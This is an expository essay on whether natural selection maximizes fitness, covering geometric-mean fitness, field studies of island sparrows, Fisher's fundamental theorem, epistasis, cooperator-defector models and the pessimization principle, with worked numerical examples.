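Suppose two types of annual plant breed true, and dry and wet years are equally likely. Plants of the steady type leave 2 offspring each in any year. Plants of the variable type leave an average of 1 in a dry year and 3.6 in a wet one, so their arithmetic mean is higher, at (1 + 3.6) ÷ 2 = 2.3. But numbers of descendants multiply from year to year. Over one dry year and one wet year, the variable type multiplies by 1 × 3.6 = 3.6, and the steady type by 2 × 2 = 4. The variable type's long-run growth factor is therefore the square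 root of 3.6, or about 1.9 a year, compared with 2 for the steady type.

| | Steady type | Variable type |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of offspring per year | 2 | 2.3 |
| Long-run growth factor per year | 2 | About 1.9 |
| Descendants of one plant after 10 dry and 10 wet years | About 1,050,000 | About 366,000 |

The arithmetic mean correctly gives the number of descendants averaged over all possible sequences of weather. By that measure, one variable plant has 2.3²⁰, or about 17 million, descendants after 20 years, far more than a steady plant. Most of that average comes from the minority of sequences with many wet years. The chance that the variable type is ahead is about 41 per cent after 20 years, 18 per cent after 100 and less than 0.5 per cent after 1,000. "Expected contribution to later generations" is therefore ambiguous, because the expected *number* of descendants can stay higher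 for a type that will almost certainly fall behind.

The growth factor of 1.9 is a geometric mean, which the population geneticist John Gillespie recommended in 1977 as the best measure of fitness where the environment fluctuates over time. It can be approximated by dividing the variance by twice the arithmetic mean and subtracting the result from the arithmetic mean, which gives 2.3 − (1.69 ÷ 4.6), or about 1.93. Variance lowers the growth factor here because all the variable plants have their bad years together. If each plant's good and bad years were independent of the others', as in the winning gamble of Robson's example, the variable type would win.

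Pence and Ramsey argue that all three counterexamples tell against Brandon's formula and not against the idea that fitness is a propensity. Their replacement is:

fitness = exp [ limit, as t grows, of (1 ÷ t) × the average of ln(number of descendants at time t) ]

The formula averages the logarithm of family size at some distant time t over every family an organism might found, weighting each family by its probability. Dividing this average by t gives a growth rate per unit of time, and taking the exponential gives a growth factor. This factor is 2 for the steady plants and about 1.9 for the variable ones. The formula ranks the early breeder above the late one because it measures time in years, not generations, and it accounts for sterility however late that appears. Over a single generation with little variation, it reduces to Brandon's average.

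This formula has trouble with extinction. Any real organism might die childless, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, that possibility would make the whole average minus infinity. Pence and Ramsey admit that their assumption about survival is biologically unrealistic, and suggest treating a line as extinct when it falls below some small size. The formula also assumes that crowding does not affect reproduction, which excludes a great many real populations, though Pence and Ramsey point to more elaborate versions that can handle crowding. Still, the repair weakens the case for the statistical view, since one of the main reasons for adopting that view was that every formula for the propensity seemed to have counterexamples.

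Brandon objected to long-term definitions of fitness in general, arguing that selection happens one generation at a time and so cannot be sensitive to what will happen many generations later. Pence and Ramsey compare fitness to the half-life of uranium, which describes what a sample will do over a very long time even though each atom's decay does not depend on the future. The plant example supports their comparison. Selection favours the variable type in every wet year and the steady type in every dry year, and the steady type's eventual success is the product of those yearly results. A biologist who judged the types only by their average offspring in one year would be misled, but selection does not rely on that average.

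A mutation that raised the number of offspring at first but caused sterility 30 generations later might displace every alternative before the damage appeared. Selection would then have favored short-run success at the expense of long-run success.

### What counts in the field predict

Field biologists can rarely follow families for long, so they use short-term measures such as lifespan or the number of young an animal produces in its lifetime. Family trees for two populations of island birds are complete enough to check how well these measures predict an animal's genetic contribution to later generations.

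Reid, Nietlisbach and colleagues (2019), in *Individuals' expected genetic contributions to future generations*, studied song sparrows on Mandarte Island in Canada. They assigned each adult hatched between 1992 and 1994 a unique imaginary allele and simulated its passage down the real family tree 8,000 times, with a 50% chance of inheritance at each birth. The average number of copies in a later year estimates the bird's *reproductive value*, its expected genetic contribution given the descendants it actually had. These values stabilized within 20 years, or about eight generations.

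Lifespan, lifetime number of offspring, and a growth rate that gives extra weight to early offspring each typically explained less than half of the variation in the birds' reproductive value. This was mainly because some birds had several offspring but left no descendants on the island in the long run.

In *What is the best fitness measure in wild populations?*, Alif, Dunning and colleagues (2022) did a similar study of house sparrows on Lundy, an island off the south-west coast of England. Of 111 lineages that began between 1999 and 2002, only 43 survived to 2018. The founders they could score produced 2,054 eggs, of which 881 became fledglings and 294 became recruits, meaning birds that went on to breed. Counts of eggs, hatchlings and fledglings did not correlate significantly with reproductive value. Counts of recruits had a significant correlation, but not a strong one.

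Alif and colleagues calculated these correlations only for lineages that survived, which leaves out the clearest failures. When they included extinct lineages and tried to predict survival, the number of recruits was again the best predictor, and the number of fledglings helped somewhat. Part of the link between recruits and lineage survival is automatic, since a bird with no recruits has no lineage to survive. Counting recruits also credits parents with their offspring's survival, which may be due to the offspring's own genes.

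Both studies give reason to doubt that one generation's count shows who will contribute genes to the distant future. They don't show that lifetime counts are bad measures of fitness as a propensity. Reproductive value is calculated from an animal's actual family tree, so it includes the luck of its children and grandchildren, and no one could have predicted all of that from the animal's own abilities.

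The choice of fitness measure can also change which traits selection appears to favour. *Different proxies, different stories?* compares seven measures of fitness in female bighorn sheep. All seven were positively correlated, but some only weakly. Longevity was the most important influence on most of them, while the importance of environmental conditions varied between measures.

### Selecting on the body to change the genes

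An organism's *phenotype* is its observable traits, and its *genotype* is the genetic make-up it inherits. A tree may be tall because of its genes or because it sprouted in good soil, and selection for tall trees favours both kinds. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) models this problem and finds that stronger selection can slow adaptation.

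Each generation in the model has N offspring. An offspring's genetic value is its parent's value plus a random mutation, and its phenotype is that genetic value plus random noise, which represents accidents of development and environment. The K offspring with the highest phenotypes become the next parents, and each has the same number of young. They pass on their genetic values but not their noise. The question is how fast the average genetic value rises.

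When K of N offspring become parents, the strength of selection is given by γ = log K ÷ log N. With a million offspring, γ is 1/2 if 1,000 become parents and 1/3 if only 100 do, so a lower γ means stricter selection. As γ falls from near 1, adaptation speeds up at first. But if the noise is larger than the mutations, lowering γ beyond a certain threshold slows adaptation. When the noise is typically m times as large as the mutations, and m is a whole number, this threshold is (m − 1) ÷ (m + 1).

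| Typical size of noise compared with mutations | Threshold γ | Parents per million offspring at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | No threshold |
| 2 times as large | 1/3 | 100 |
| 3 times as large | 1/2 | 1,000 |
| 9 times as large | 4/5 | About 63,000 |

The slowdown happens because few offspring have the best genes, and most of those have ordinary luck. Offspring with merely good genes are numerous enough that some have extraordinary luck. If the cut-off is high enough, only the extraordinarily lucky pass it, and the best genotypes are lost every time. Talyigás and colleagues call this "selection of the luckiest". With a lower cut-off, the best genotypes get through along with many lucky but mediocre ones, and later generations can build on them. If the noise is smaller than the mutations, a very high phenotype is mostly a sign of very good genes, and there is no cut-off above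 which this slowdown occurs.

At a fixed strength of selection, reducing the noise also has an unexpected effect on genetic diversity, which first falls and then rises again, with the lowest point near the threshold. Talyigás and colleagues measured diversity by how many generations back, on average, two randomly chosen individuals have a common ancestor. In the luck-dominated range, this number is roughly the size of the noise divided by the size of the mutations. If the noise is 10 times as large as the mutations and γ is 1/2, two individuals typically share an ancestor only about 10 generations back. Nearly everyone then descends from a few individuals at the extreme edge of the population. Once the noise is low enough for the best genotypes to get through selection, ancestors come from a wider range of genetic values and diversity recovers.

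Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, also found an advantage in moderate selection, but for a different reason. In their model, which has no noise between genotype and phenotype, very strong selection leaves too few distinct variants to estimate well which directions lead to higher fitness.

Talyigás and colleagues present their result as a case of Goodhart's law. The law fits their result better than it fits a biologist's offspring counts, because here the proxy determines who reproduces. But the case is mild, since the average genetic value keeps rising beyond the threshold, only more slowly than it would with more parents. Someone would also need to have the goal of raising it as fast as possible. A plant breeder might have that goal and could choose K accordingly, but nobody chooses K in the wild.

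The model is highly idealized. Selection acts on a single trait that can improve without limit, and the environment never changes. The main version is asexual, though a sexual version behaves in much the same way. The exact threshold holds only for infinitely large populations, and finite ones approach it very slowly, so the numbers of parents in the table are rough guides. But simulations with 100,000 offspring show the same rise and fall in the speed of adaptation.

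Fertility is a bigger obstacle to applying the model to wild animals. The model fixes the total number of offspring, so stricter selection means larger families. At γ = 1/2 with a million offspring in total, each parent has 1,000, which is plausible for many fish and trees but not for sparrows or wolves. Talyigás and colleagues propose a test with microbes. An experimenter would make them swim through a tube towards food and let only a chosen fraction of the fastest reproduce.

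## Does natural selection reliably raise average fitness?

If selection has an objective, population mean fitness is an obvious candidate, because a population with a higher mean leaves more offspring. The usual arguments that selection raises it come from two founders of population genetics, Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher. Wright pictured populations climbing hills whose height is mean fitness, and Fisher's theorem seemed to prove that mean fitness always rises. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, argues that Fisher meant something else and that almost everyone misread him until the 1970s.

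### Wright's adaptive landscape

Each position on Wright's landscape is a possible genetic make-up of a population, and its height is the population's mean fitness. Selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak. This may be a low peak, and selection prevents the population from crossing the valley of lower fitness between it and a higher one.

Wright thought chance could solve this problem. In a small, partly isolated population, drift can change gene frequencies enough to carry the population across a valley, and selection then takes it up the other side. Fisher doubted that small populations were necessary. He and the geneticist E. B. Ford found that gene frequencies in a wild population changed more from year to year than chance could explain, and they concluded that changing conditions could shift large populations too. According to Frank, the two men's 30-year fight was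 mainly about drift. Their disagreement leaves open whether selection always raises a population's average fitness.

### When mean fitness has to rise

There is a simple case in which it does. Suppose a population consists of several asexual types, each with a constant absolute fitness, and there is no mutation. Type *i* makes up a share pᵢ of the population and leaves wᵢ offspring per member. The mean fitness, W, is the sum of all the pᵢwᵢ. The change in one generation follows in three steps:

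1. Each type's new share is its old share times its relative fitness, or pᵢwᵢ ÷ W.
2. The new mean is the sum of new shares times fitnesses, or (sum of pᵢwᵢ²) ÷ W.
3. Subtracting the old mean gives a change of [(sum of pᵢwᵢ²) − W²] ÷ W.

The expression in square brackets is the average of the squared fitnesses minus the square of the average, which is the variance in fitness. So:

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

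A variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall. If two types are equally common and have fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.2, the mean is 1.1. Each type is 0.1 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.01. Dividing the variance by the mean gives the increase in one generation, about 0.009, which raises the mean to about 1.109. After ten generations the fitter type makes up 86 per cent of the population and the mean is 1.17. The mean approaches 1.2 and stops there, because a population with only one type has no variance. Selection can raise the mean only to the fitness of the best type already present, which may be low.

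*Natural selection as coarsening* (Smerlak, 2017) derives a continuous-time version, in which the rate of change of mean fitness equals the variance in fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the generation-by-generation version from the Price equation, and adds that mean fitness is guaranteed to rise only when mutation rates are very low. If everyone in the example has fitness 1.2 and one in a hundred offspring mutates to the inferior type, mean fitness falls to 1.198.

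### How sex can lower the mean

Sexual reproduction can also prevent selection from raising mean fitness. Birch notes that mean fitness still rises reliably if only one locus affects fitness, mating is random, genotypes differ only in survival and their fitnesses are constant. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran showed that mean fitness may not rise when two loci affect fitness.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Each organism carries one copy of each gene. One locus has the alleles A and a, and another has B and b. The alleles work well only in certain combinations, an interaction that geneticists call epistasis. An AB individual leaves 3 offspring, an ab individual leaves 2, and the mismatched types Ab and aB leave 1 each. The population starts with equal numbers of AB and ab, so its mean fitness is 2.5.

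If the organisms were asexual, the share of AB would rise to 60 per cent and mean fitness to 2.6, as in the field of tall and short plants. If instead they mate at random, and each offspring takes each of its two alleles from either parent with equal probability, matings between AB and ab produce 48 per cent of the offspring. Half of these offspring are mismatched, so the next generation is 48 per cent AB, 28 per cent ab and 12 per cent each of the two mismatched types. Its mean fitness is 2.24.

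Selection has raised the shares of both A and B from 50 to 60 per cent, but mean fitness has fallen. An allele spreads if its current carriers do well, regardless of which alleles it will be combined with in their offspring. In this example, mean fitness starts rising again in the next generation and approaches 3 as AB takes over.

*The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists three broader conclusions that Moran drew. Mean fitness does not depend on allele frequencies alone, it can fall from one generation to the next, and populations do not generally stop changing at peaks or other level points of mean fitness. A population can stop changing even where a small genetic change would raise its mean fitness, because mating breaks up good combinations of alleles as fast as selection builds them. Moran took this to discredit the idea of an adaptive landscape,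 and later work by Warren Ewens and Samuel Karlin supported him.

### Cooperators and defectors

Mean fitness can also fall in an asexual population, if the types affect each other's reproduction. Suppose the population contains cooperators, who each give up one offspring to provide a benefit that everybody shares, and defectors, who share the benefit but give up nothing. If p is the share of cooperators, their fitness is 1 + 3p and the defectors' is 2 + 3p. Defectors always leave one more offspring than cooperators, so they spread. Mean fitness is 2 + 2p, so it falls as they spread, from 4 when everyone cooperates to 2 when nobody does.

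When the cooperators' share p is 0.9, cooperators leave 3.7 offspring each and defectors leave 4.7, for a mean of 3.80. In the next generation, the cooperators' share falls to 0.9 × 3.7 ÷ 3.8, or about 0.876, and the mean falls to about 3.75. The mean keeps falling every generation until the cooperators are gone and it reaches 2.

| Generation | Share of cooperators | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
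| 0 | 90% | 3.80 |
| 5 | 72% | 3.44 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.70 |
| 15 | 4% | 2.09 |
| Eventually | 0% | 2.00 |

Selection alone moves this population downhill to the lowest point on Wright's landscape, where average fitness is at its minimum. The model has no mutation, drift or migration, and its environment never changes. The tall trees in the forest model also won by outcompeting their neighbours at everyone's expense.

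Dependence between types does not always lower mean fitness this much. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, describe three types that help one another in a ring, with each type reproducing faster when the one before it is common. For one set of interaction strengths, the population settles at about 33, 28 and 39 per cent of the three types. Mean fitness would be highest at about 27, 38 and 35 per cent, but only about 3 per cent higher than where the population settles. Mean fitness can fall as well as rise before the population settles.

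### Splitting the change in two

In the cooperation example, defectors leave more offspring than cooperators, so their spread would by itself raise mean fitness. But it also lowers everyone's fitness, because fewer cooperators remain to provide the shared benefit.

These effects can be calculated separately. If the fitnesses stayed at 3.7 and 4.7 while the shares changed, the mean would rise from 3.800 to about 3.824. This direct gain of about 0.024 equals the variance in fitness divided by the mean (0.09 ÷ 3.8), as in the simple case. The cooperators' share also falls by about 0.024, which worsens the social environment and lowers each individual's fitness by three times that amount, or about 0.071. The total change is about −0.047. In this model the loss is three times the gain in every generation.

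Fisher's theorem concerns only the direct gain. Fisher stated in 1930 that the rate of increase in fitness of any organism equals its genetic variance in fitness. Most readers, including Wright, took "fitness" to mean the average fitness of the species, and Wright cited the theorem in support of his landscape. These readers had to explain why Fisher called the theorem exact when exceptions were easy to find. Fisher constructed one himself in 1941 and later denied ever having written about mean fitness in Wright's sense.

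George Price found the key in 1972, and Ewens gave a full proof of the theorem on this reading in 1989. Frank and Slatkin (1992), in *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, express the idea with the same split:

total change in mean fitness = change in the old environment + change caused by the new environment

According to the theorem, the change in average fitness, measured in the old environment, equals the genetic variance in fitness. (When time is counted in generations, the variance must be divided by average fitness, as above.) The theorem doesn't predict the other term, so it allows average fitness to rise, fall or stay the same overall.

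Fisher's variance is the *additive* genetic variance, which leaves out some genetic differences. An allele's average effect is the average change in fitness from switching one copy to its alternative in each individual that carries it. The additive variance is the variance that these average effects produce when added up. Where malaria has brought the sickle-cell allele to equilibrium, people's genes still make a large difference to their survival, but neither allele does better on average, so the additive variance is zero and selection doesn't change their frequencies.

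Fisher used "environment" in an equally technical sense. It included the weather, competitors and crowding, but also the frequencies of all the genes in the population. An allele's environment includes the other alleles in the same body. The theorem therefore still holds in examples like Moran's, where average fitness falls even though the fitness of each combination never changes. The loss counts as environmental because the alleles now occur alongside different alleles.

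### Fisher's balance

Fisher thought that selection's effect on mean fitness is usually nearly cancelled by what he called the deterioration of the environment. He reasoned that a species whose mean growth rate stayed above zero would overrun the world, and one whose rate stayed below zero would soon disappear. Often the deterioration is the improvement of competitors, which are also under selection.

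Frank and Slatkin apply this to the puzzle of why clutches in many bird populations do not get larger, even though clutch size varies genetically and larger clutches would bring higher fitness. They discuss a model by Fred Cooke and colleagues in which a bird's clutch depends on its territory, and its territory depends on how aggressive it is compared with its neighbours. Suppose 50 birds share 100 hectares and each lays two eggs per hectare of its territory. At first, half the birds are aggressive and hold 2.4 hectares each, while the others hold 1.6, so their clutches average 4.8 and 3.2 eggs. Selection favours aggression, but once every bird is aggressive, each holds 2 hectares and lays 4 eggs, which was also the average at the start.

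If birds instead evolve to raise more eggs per hectare, the land can support more birds. Each bird then has less space, so the average clutch again stays the same. The improvement produces a larger population, which is the form Fisher expected most of the gain to take. Mean fitness does not rise in either version, although the more efficient birds are arguably better adapted, unlike the more aggressive ones.

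Price was disappointed that Fisher had meant only this. He thought a theorem about fitness measured against a fixed standard would be much more interesting. Frank and Slatkin reply that how to divide up a change is a matter of taste, and that Fisher's way usefully draws attention to ecology. For example, a biologist who predicts larger clutches because selection strongly favours them has overlooked the effect of neighbours.

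### Is the direct gain what selection does?

The theorem could still support the weaker claim that Birch labels MAX-B. Perhaps selection always pushes mean fitness upwards, but other factors sometimes push it down harder.

Birch rejects it because the split does not separate the effects of selection from everything else. Selection changes gene frequencies, and the new frequencies change how well each allele does. The loss of 0.071 in the cooperation example comes from the same births as the gain of 0.024, so counting only the gain as the effect of selection leaves out a loss that selection also caused.

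Okasha suggests a more careful wording, in which the theorem describes selection in a constant environment. Birch accepts that this makes sense if the environment includes other genes, but points out that such an environment can't stay constant when selection itself changes it. For example, no generation of the population ever has the mean of 3.824. The reworded claim is effectively that selection raises mean fitness when genes don't interact and frequencies don't matter, which was already well known.

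Alan Grafen defends Fisher in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020). He argues that Darwin's explanation of good design needs some way to isolate the improving effect of selection, and that Fisher's critics have not offered a better one. He also points out that Fisher gave a formula for the total change only ten pages after the theorem:

rate of change of mean fitness = additive genetic variance − deterioration of the environment − effect of crowding

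When Grafen worked this out for a trait with a moving optimum, he found two further terms. Mutation lowers mean fitness by spreading individuals away from the optimum, and selection raises it by reducing that spread. Fisher's variance leaves out the gain from reduced spread, so even on a sympathetic reading it is not quite the whole effect of selection.

Grafen has a good case for using the split to study how organisms come to look designed, much as an engineer can ask what improves one part while the rest of the machine stays the same. But this does not make mean fitness the objective of selection, because a process with that objective would not remove all the cooperators. Ewens interprets the direct gain more modestly, as the part of the change that a biologist can calculate without knowing who mates with whom. In *The fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2024), he calls Fisher's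 result perhaps the most interesting in the classical theory, and certainly the most controversial.

### Measuring the gain in wild animals

Biologists can estimate the direct gain in wild populations from the additive genetic variance in *relative* fitness, which equals the proportion by which selection would raise mean fitness in one generation if nothing else changed. For the two types with fitnesses of 1.0 and 1.2, it is 0.008, or 0.8 per cent.

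*Genetic variance in fitness indicates rapid contemporary adaptive evolution in wild animals* (Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues, 2022) estimated genetic variance in fitness for 19 populations of 15 species, six of them birds and nine mammals. Field teams had followed these populations for 11 to 63 years and recorded 249,430 individuals. The study measured fitness as the number of offspring an animal had in its lifetime, whether or not they survived, and included the many animals that died young and left none. It then used family trees to estimate how far relatives resembled each other in fitness because of shared genes, while allowing for inbreeding, mothers' influence, year of birth and other sources of resemblance.

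The estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.497, with a median of 0.10. The average across populations was 0.185 (95 per cent credible interval 0.088 to 0.303), about twice the average of earlier estimates. About half of the populations showed clear evidence of some genetic variance in fitness. But inherited differences accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total variation in fitness, because luck and circumstances strongly affect how many offspring an animal has.

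A variance of 0.10 means that average fitness rises by 10 per cent per generation, which would make it 2.6 times as high after ten generations if the gains continued. Bonnet and colleagues calculated that 11 of the 19 populations could recover from a one-third loss of fitness in fewer than ten generations, provided that the variance stayed the same and nothing worked against selection. But none of the populations grew at the rate implied by these figures. Something cancelled the gains, as Fisher had expected, though the study could not identify the cause. The researchers think that without continuing selection many of these populations would have grown more slowly or shrunk.

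Two later studies give reasons for caution. Moiron, Charmantier and Bouwhuis (2022), in *The quantitative genetics of fitness in a wild seabird*, used 28 years of records on about 6,000 common terns and found effectively zero genetic variance in lifetime fitness, though the estimate was very uncertain. Tuliozi, Archie and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime fitness and annual survival are heritable and highly genetically correlated*, found that genes accounted for about a quarter of the variation in lifetime breeding success among female baboons in Kenya. All of that genetic variance came from whether a female survived long enough to raise her first infant. The baboons' observed traits changed more slowly than the estimates predicted. A worsening environment may have hidden the genetic change, or the social life that relatives share may have inflated the estimate of genetic variance.

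### Growing parents and offspring side by side

Botanists can store seed and grow the same generation again in a later year's weather, which isn't possible in long-term studies of wild animals. Shaw, Geyer and colleagues (*Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field*, 2026) did this with partridge pea, an annual plant, at three sites in Minnesota and Iowa. They crossed plants to produce families of known parentage and sowed seed from the same families in three successive years. In the second and third years, they also sowed the offspring of the previous year's plants among the original families. They measured fitness as the number of seeds produced per seed planted.

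Shaw and colleagues estimated the gain from selection by weighting each family by its own seed output, which is equivalent to dividing the variance among families by the mean. The gains were between 8 and 27 per cent of mean fitness, generally well below what the theorem predicted from the additive genetic variance. Differences between years were usually much larger. At one Iowa site, seed from the same families yielded 3.6 seeds per seed planted in 2016 and 1.1 in 2017.

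The offspring are a stricter test because they show whether the gain carried over. At McCarthy Lake in Minnesota in 2016, they produced 2.1 seeds each, compared with 1.4 for plants from their parents' families in the same season. At the Iowa site in 2017, the offspring produced only 0.4, compared with 1.1 for the parental families. Across all six comparisons, the offspring did clearly better in two, about the same in one and worse in three. One reason is that families that did well in one year often did badly in the next, so selection in the first year had favoured plants that were poorly suited to the second. Some offspring may also have been inbred, since bees, not the researchers, pollinated their parents. The experiment gives evidence that selection adds to fitness in the conditions in which it acts, but little evidence that fitness builds up steadily from year to year.

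### Which losses selection causes

The mean fitness of a wild population can stagnate or fall for reasons unrelated to selection. *Causes of maladaptation* (Brady, Bolnick and colleagues, 2019) compares a population to a volley of arrows and the best possible traits to a target. The arrows can miss because something happens to them, because something outside moves or damages the target, or because the arrows themselves change the target. This last group, called feedbacks, includes traits that spread because they help the individuals that have them, but lower the whole population's fitness as they spread.

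| Cause of the loss | Example | Part played by selection |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation | Slightly harmful mutations build up in small populations | Removes some of them |
| Drift and inbreeding | Inbreeding cut the winter survival of female bighorn lambs by 40 per cent | Too weak to prevent the loss |
| Migration | Stick insects arrive from elsewhere with the wrong camouflage | Removes conspicuous insects |
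| Outside change | Light reflected from windows leads insects to lay eggs on the glass | Favoured the response under earlier conditions |
| Evolution of another species | A parasite evolves to evade its host's immune system | Benefits the parasite at the host's expense |
| Evolution within the species | Individuals evolve to consume more of a shared food supply | Causes the loss |

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what would happen to mean fitness if all types reproduced equally. Without selection, the stick insects' camouflage would get worse. The cooperators would stay at 90 per cent and the mean at 3.80, so selection causes the whole decline in that case. In the two-locus example, if AB and ab had left equal numbers of offspring, random mating would have cut the mean from 2.5 to 2.125. With selection it fell only to 2.24, so the reshuffling of genes caused the decline and selection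 made it smaller.

Some losses have more than one cause. Very strong selection can kill so many individuals that the survivors suffer from inbreeding and drift, which may harm the population more than adapting helped it. Brady and colleagues think this is rare. A biologist also can't identify the cause of a loss from its size. The American Society of Naturalists' summary of a 2024 model by Engen and Sæther describes how mutation, drift and fluctuating conditions keep producing genetic variance in fitness while mean fitness stays constant. In such a population, selection continually offsets damage from other sources. The flat growth of Bonnet's populations is as consistent with this explanation as with an arms race between increasingly aggressive birds.

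Brady and colleagues distinguish two kinds of maladaptation. A population is *relatively* maladapted if its fitness is below some standard of comparison, such as the best it could achieve, and *absolutely* maladapted if its members leave too few offspring to replace themselves. The population of defectors is only relatively maladapted, because its members leave 2 offspring each, which is enough to replace themselves but fewer than the 4 they would leave if all were cooperators. If a harsher climate cut every fitness in the example to 40 per cent of its value, the shares of cooperators and defectors would change exactly as before, but mean fitness would fall from 1.52 to 0.8, so selection would turn a growing population into a shrinking one.

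## Under what conditions does natural selection maximize anything?

In the model of cooperators and defectors, mean fitness falls every generation, but the type that gives away less always wins. Selection in that model therefore maximizes stinginess. In other populations too, it might maximize some quantity other than mean fitness.

Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When Does Evolution Optimise?*, worked out when such a quantity exists. They call it an optimization principle, meaning a score for traits such that, whichever types are available, evolution ends at the one with the highest score. The idea would be trivial if the score didn't have to work for every set of available types. Anyone who already knows where evolution will end can invent a score that peaks there, but such a score predicts nothing, as Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011) point out in *When do optimisation arguments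 make evolutionary sense?*

### One score for traits and one for environments

In this theory, the environment is everything outside an individual that affects its births and deaths, including other members of its species. An established population partly shapes its own environment by eating food and taking up space. A rare mutant tends to spread if its invasion fitness in that environment is positive, and dies out if it is negative. The established type has an invasion fitness of zero, because in the long run its numbers neither grow without limit nor fall to zero.

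In the notation of Parvinen and Dieckmann, selection maximizes a score f if and only if:

sign of r(s, E) = sign of z(f(s), g(E))

- r(s, E) is the invasion fitness of a type with trait s in environment E.
- f(s) turns the trait, or a whole set of traits, into a single number.
- g(E) turns the environment into a single number, which is higher when the environment is easier to live in.
- z combines the two numbers and increases with both. A higher-scoring type therefore has an advantage in every environment, and an easier environment helps every type.

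Only the signs have to match, because the sign of invasion fitness determines whether a mutant can spread.

If a single score f ranks all the types, then a single score g must rank the environments. In any given environment, types at a certain score just break even, while those above it increase in number and those below it decline. This break-even score measures how harsh the environment is, so reversing its sign gives g.

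Metz and colleagues illustrate the condition with birds that compete for nest sites. Suppose there are 100 sites, which the birds occupy at random each spring, and birds without a site leave for good. Each bird with a site raises 3 young, and half of all birds, old and young, survive the winter. The population settles at 200 birds each spring. Half of them find a site, these 100 breeders and their 300 young make 400 birds, and 200 survive. For any type of bird:

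yearly growth factor = 0.5 × (1 + young raised) × chance of finding a site

This model meets the condition because the trait affects growth only through the number of young, and the environment affects it only through the chance of finding a site. A mutant that raises 4 young has a growth factor of 0.5 × 5 × 0.5, or 1.25, and takes over.

### The pessimization principle

Once the new type has taken over, there are 250 birds each spring and the chance of finding a site has dropped from 50 to 40 per cent. The environment has to get worse whenever selection maximizes a score, because an established type always breaks even. Its z stays at zero, so if f goes up, g must go down. Metz and colleagues call this the pessimization principle, or *Verelendungs* principle, after a German word for impoverishment. Gyllenberg and colleagues likewise conclude that selection that maximizes f leaves the environment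 in the worst state in which at least one available type can still live.

A simplified version of a model by Parvinen and Dieckmann shows the steps. Consumers live on a single resource, and their growth rate is:

growth rate = 0.5sN − 0.1

Here s is how intensively a consumer harvests, N is the amount of resource left, 0.5 is the rate at which consumers turn food into offspring, and 0.1 is their death rate. If s is 1, births equal deaths when N is 0.2. A mutant with an s of 2 then has a growth rate of 0.5 × 2 × 0.2 − 0.1, which is 0.1, so it spreads. As it spreads, it reduces N to 0.1, where its own births equal its deaths. At that level the original type has a growth rate of −0.05, so it disappears.

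| Harvesting intensity of the established type | Resource left | Growth rate of a rare mutant that harvests twice as intensively |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.1 |

Each mutant starts with the same advantage, but its own spread eliminates that advantage. Selection maximizes s and minimizes N, while the established population's growth rate returns to zero after each mutant takes over. If intensive harvesters also died younger, selection would instead maximize harvesting intensity divided by death rate, and evolution would stop at the type that can live on the least resource. If the resource cannot recover from low numbers, selection can drive the consumers extinct.

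Ecologists know a version of this result as the R* rule, after David Tilman's notation. When several species live on one limiting resource and their numbers stabilize, the species that can survive on the lowest level of the resource displaces the others. Metz and colleagues cite early experiments on algae and microbes that supported the rule. These experiments tested competition between existing types, so they support the ecological part of the argument but do not show that new mutants keep arising.

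"Worst" here refers only to how hard it is for an individual to survive and reproduce. The bird population grew from 200 to 250 as its environment deteriorated. In general, selection maximizes population size when crowding is the only thing that limits growth.

### Why many populations fail the test

A population fails the test if no score can rank its types. Among the scale-eating fish in the African lake, for example, left-mouthed fish can invade a population of right-mouthed fish and vice versa, so each form would need a higher score than the other.

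Three types can also beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, describe side-blotched lizards with three mating strategies. Territorial males do better than mate-guarding males, mate-guarding males do better than "sneakers", and sneakers do better than territorial males, in each case where the losing strategy is common. If selection maximized a single score, each strategy would have to score higher than the one it beats, which is impossible when the three form a circle.

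Populations can fail the condition when two features of the environment matter and types differ in how they respond to each. Suppose consumers also die from fights with one another, so their growth rate is 0.5sN − 0.1 − kC, where C is the density of consumers and k is their vulnerability to rivals. Parvinen and Dieckmann class this model as non-optimizing because both N and C affect growth. But if types differ only in s, a type grows exactly when s is greater than (0.1 + kC) ÷ (0.5N). This threshold is a single measure of the environment's harshness, so the model still meets the condition as Metz and colleagues state it. The model generally fails the condition if types also differ in k, because a good harvester can then have the advantage when rivals are few but lose it to a tough fighter when there are many.

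Small ecological details can determine whether selection maximizes anything. Epidemiologists long assumed that a disease evolves to maximize R₀, the average number of hosts that one case infects in an otherwise uninfected population. Gyllenberg and colleagues compare four models that differ only in how crowding limits the hosts. In each model, strains vary in how readily they spread and how quickly they kill.

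| Effect of crowding on the hosts | What selection on the disease maximizes |
|---|---|
| All hosts, infected or not, lower the birth rate | R₀ |
| Uninfected hosts raise the death rate in proportion to their density | A quantity other than R₀ |
| Uninfected hosts raise the death rate in proportion to the square of their density | Nothing |
| All hosts, infected or not, raise the death rate | Nothing |

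An example with invented numbers shows that the strain with the higher R₀ can lose. Suppose that uninfected hosts have a birth rate of 4 and a death rate of 1 plus their own density. A mild strain has a transmission rate of 3 and adds 1 to the death rate of infected hosts, while a deadly strain has a transmission rate of 5 and adds 4. R₀ is 1.8 for the mild strain and about 1.9 for the deadly one. But once the mild strain is established, it leaves so few uninfected hosts that a case of the deadly strain infects only 0.8 others on average. The deadly strain therefore can't invade, and if it is established first, the mild strain replaces it.

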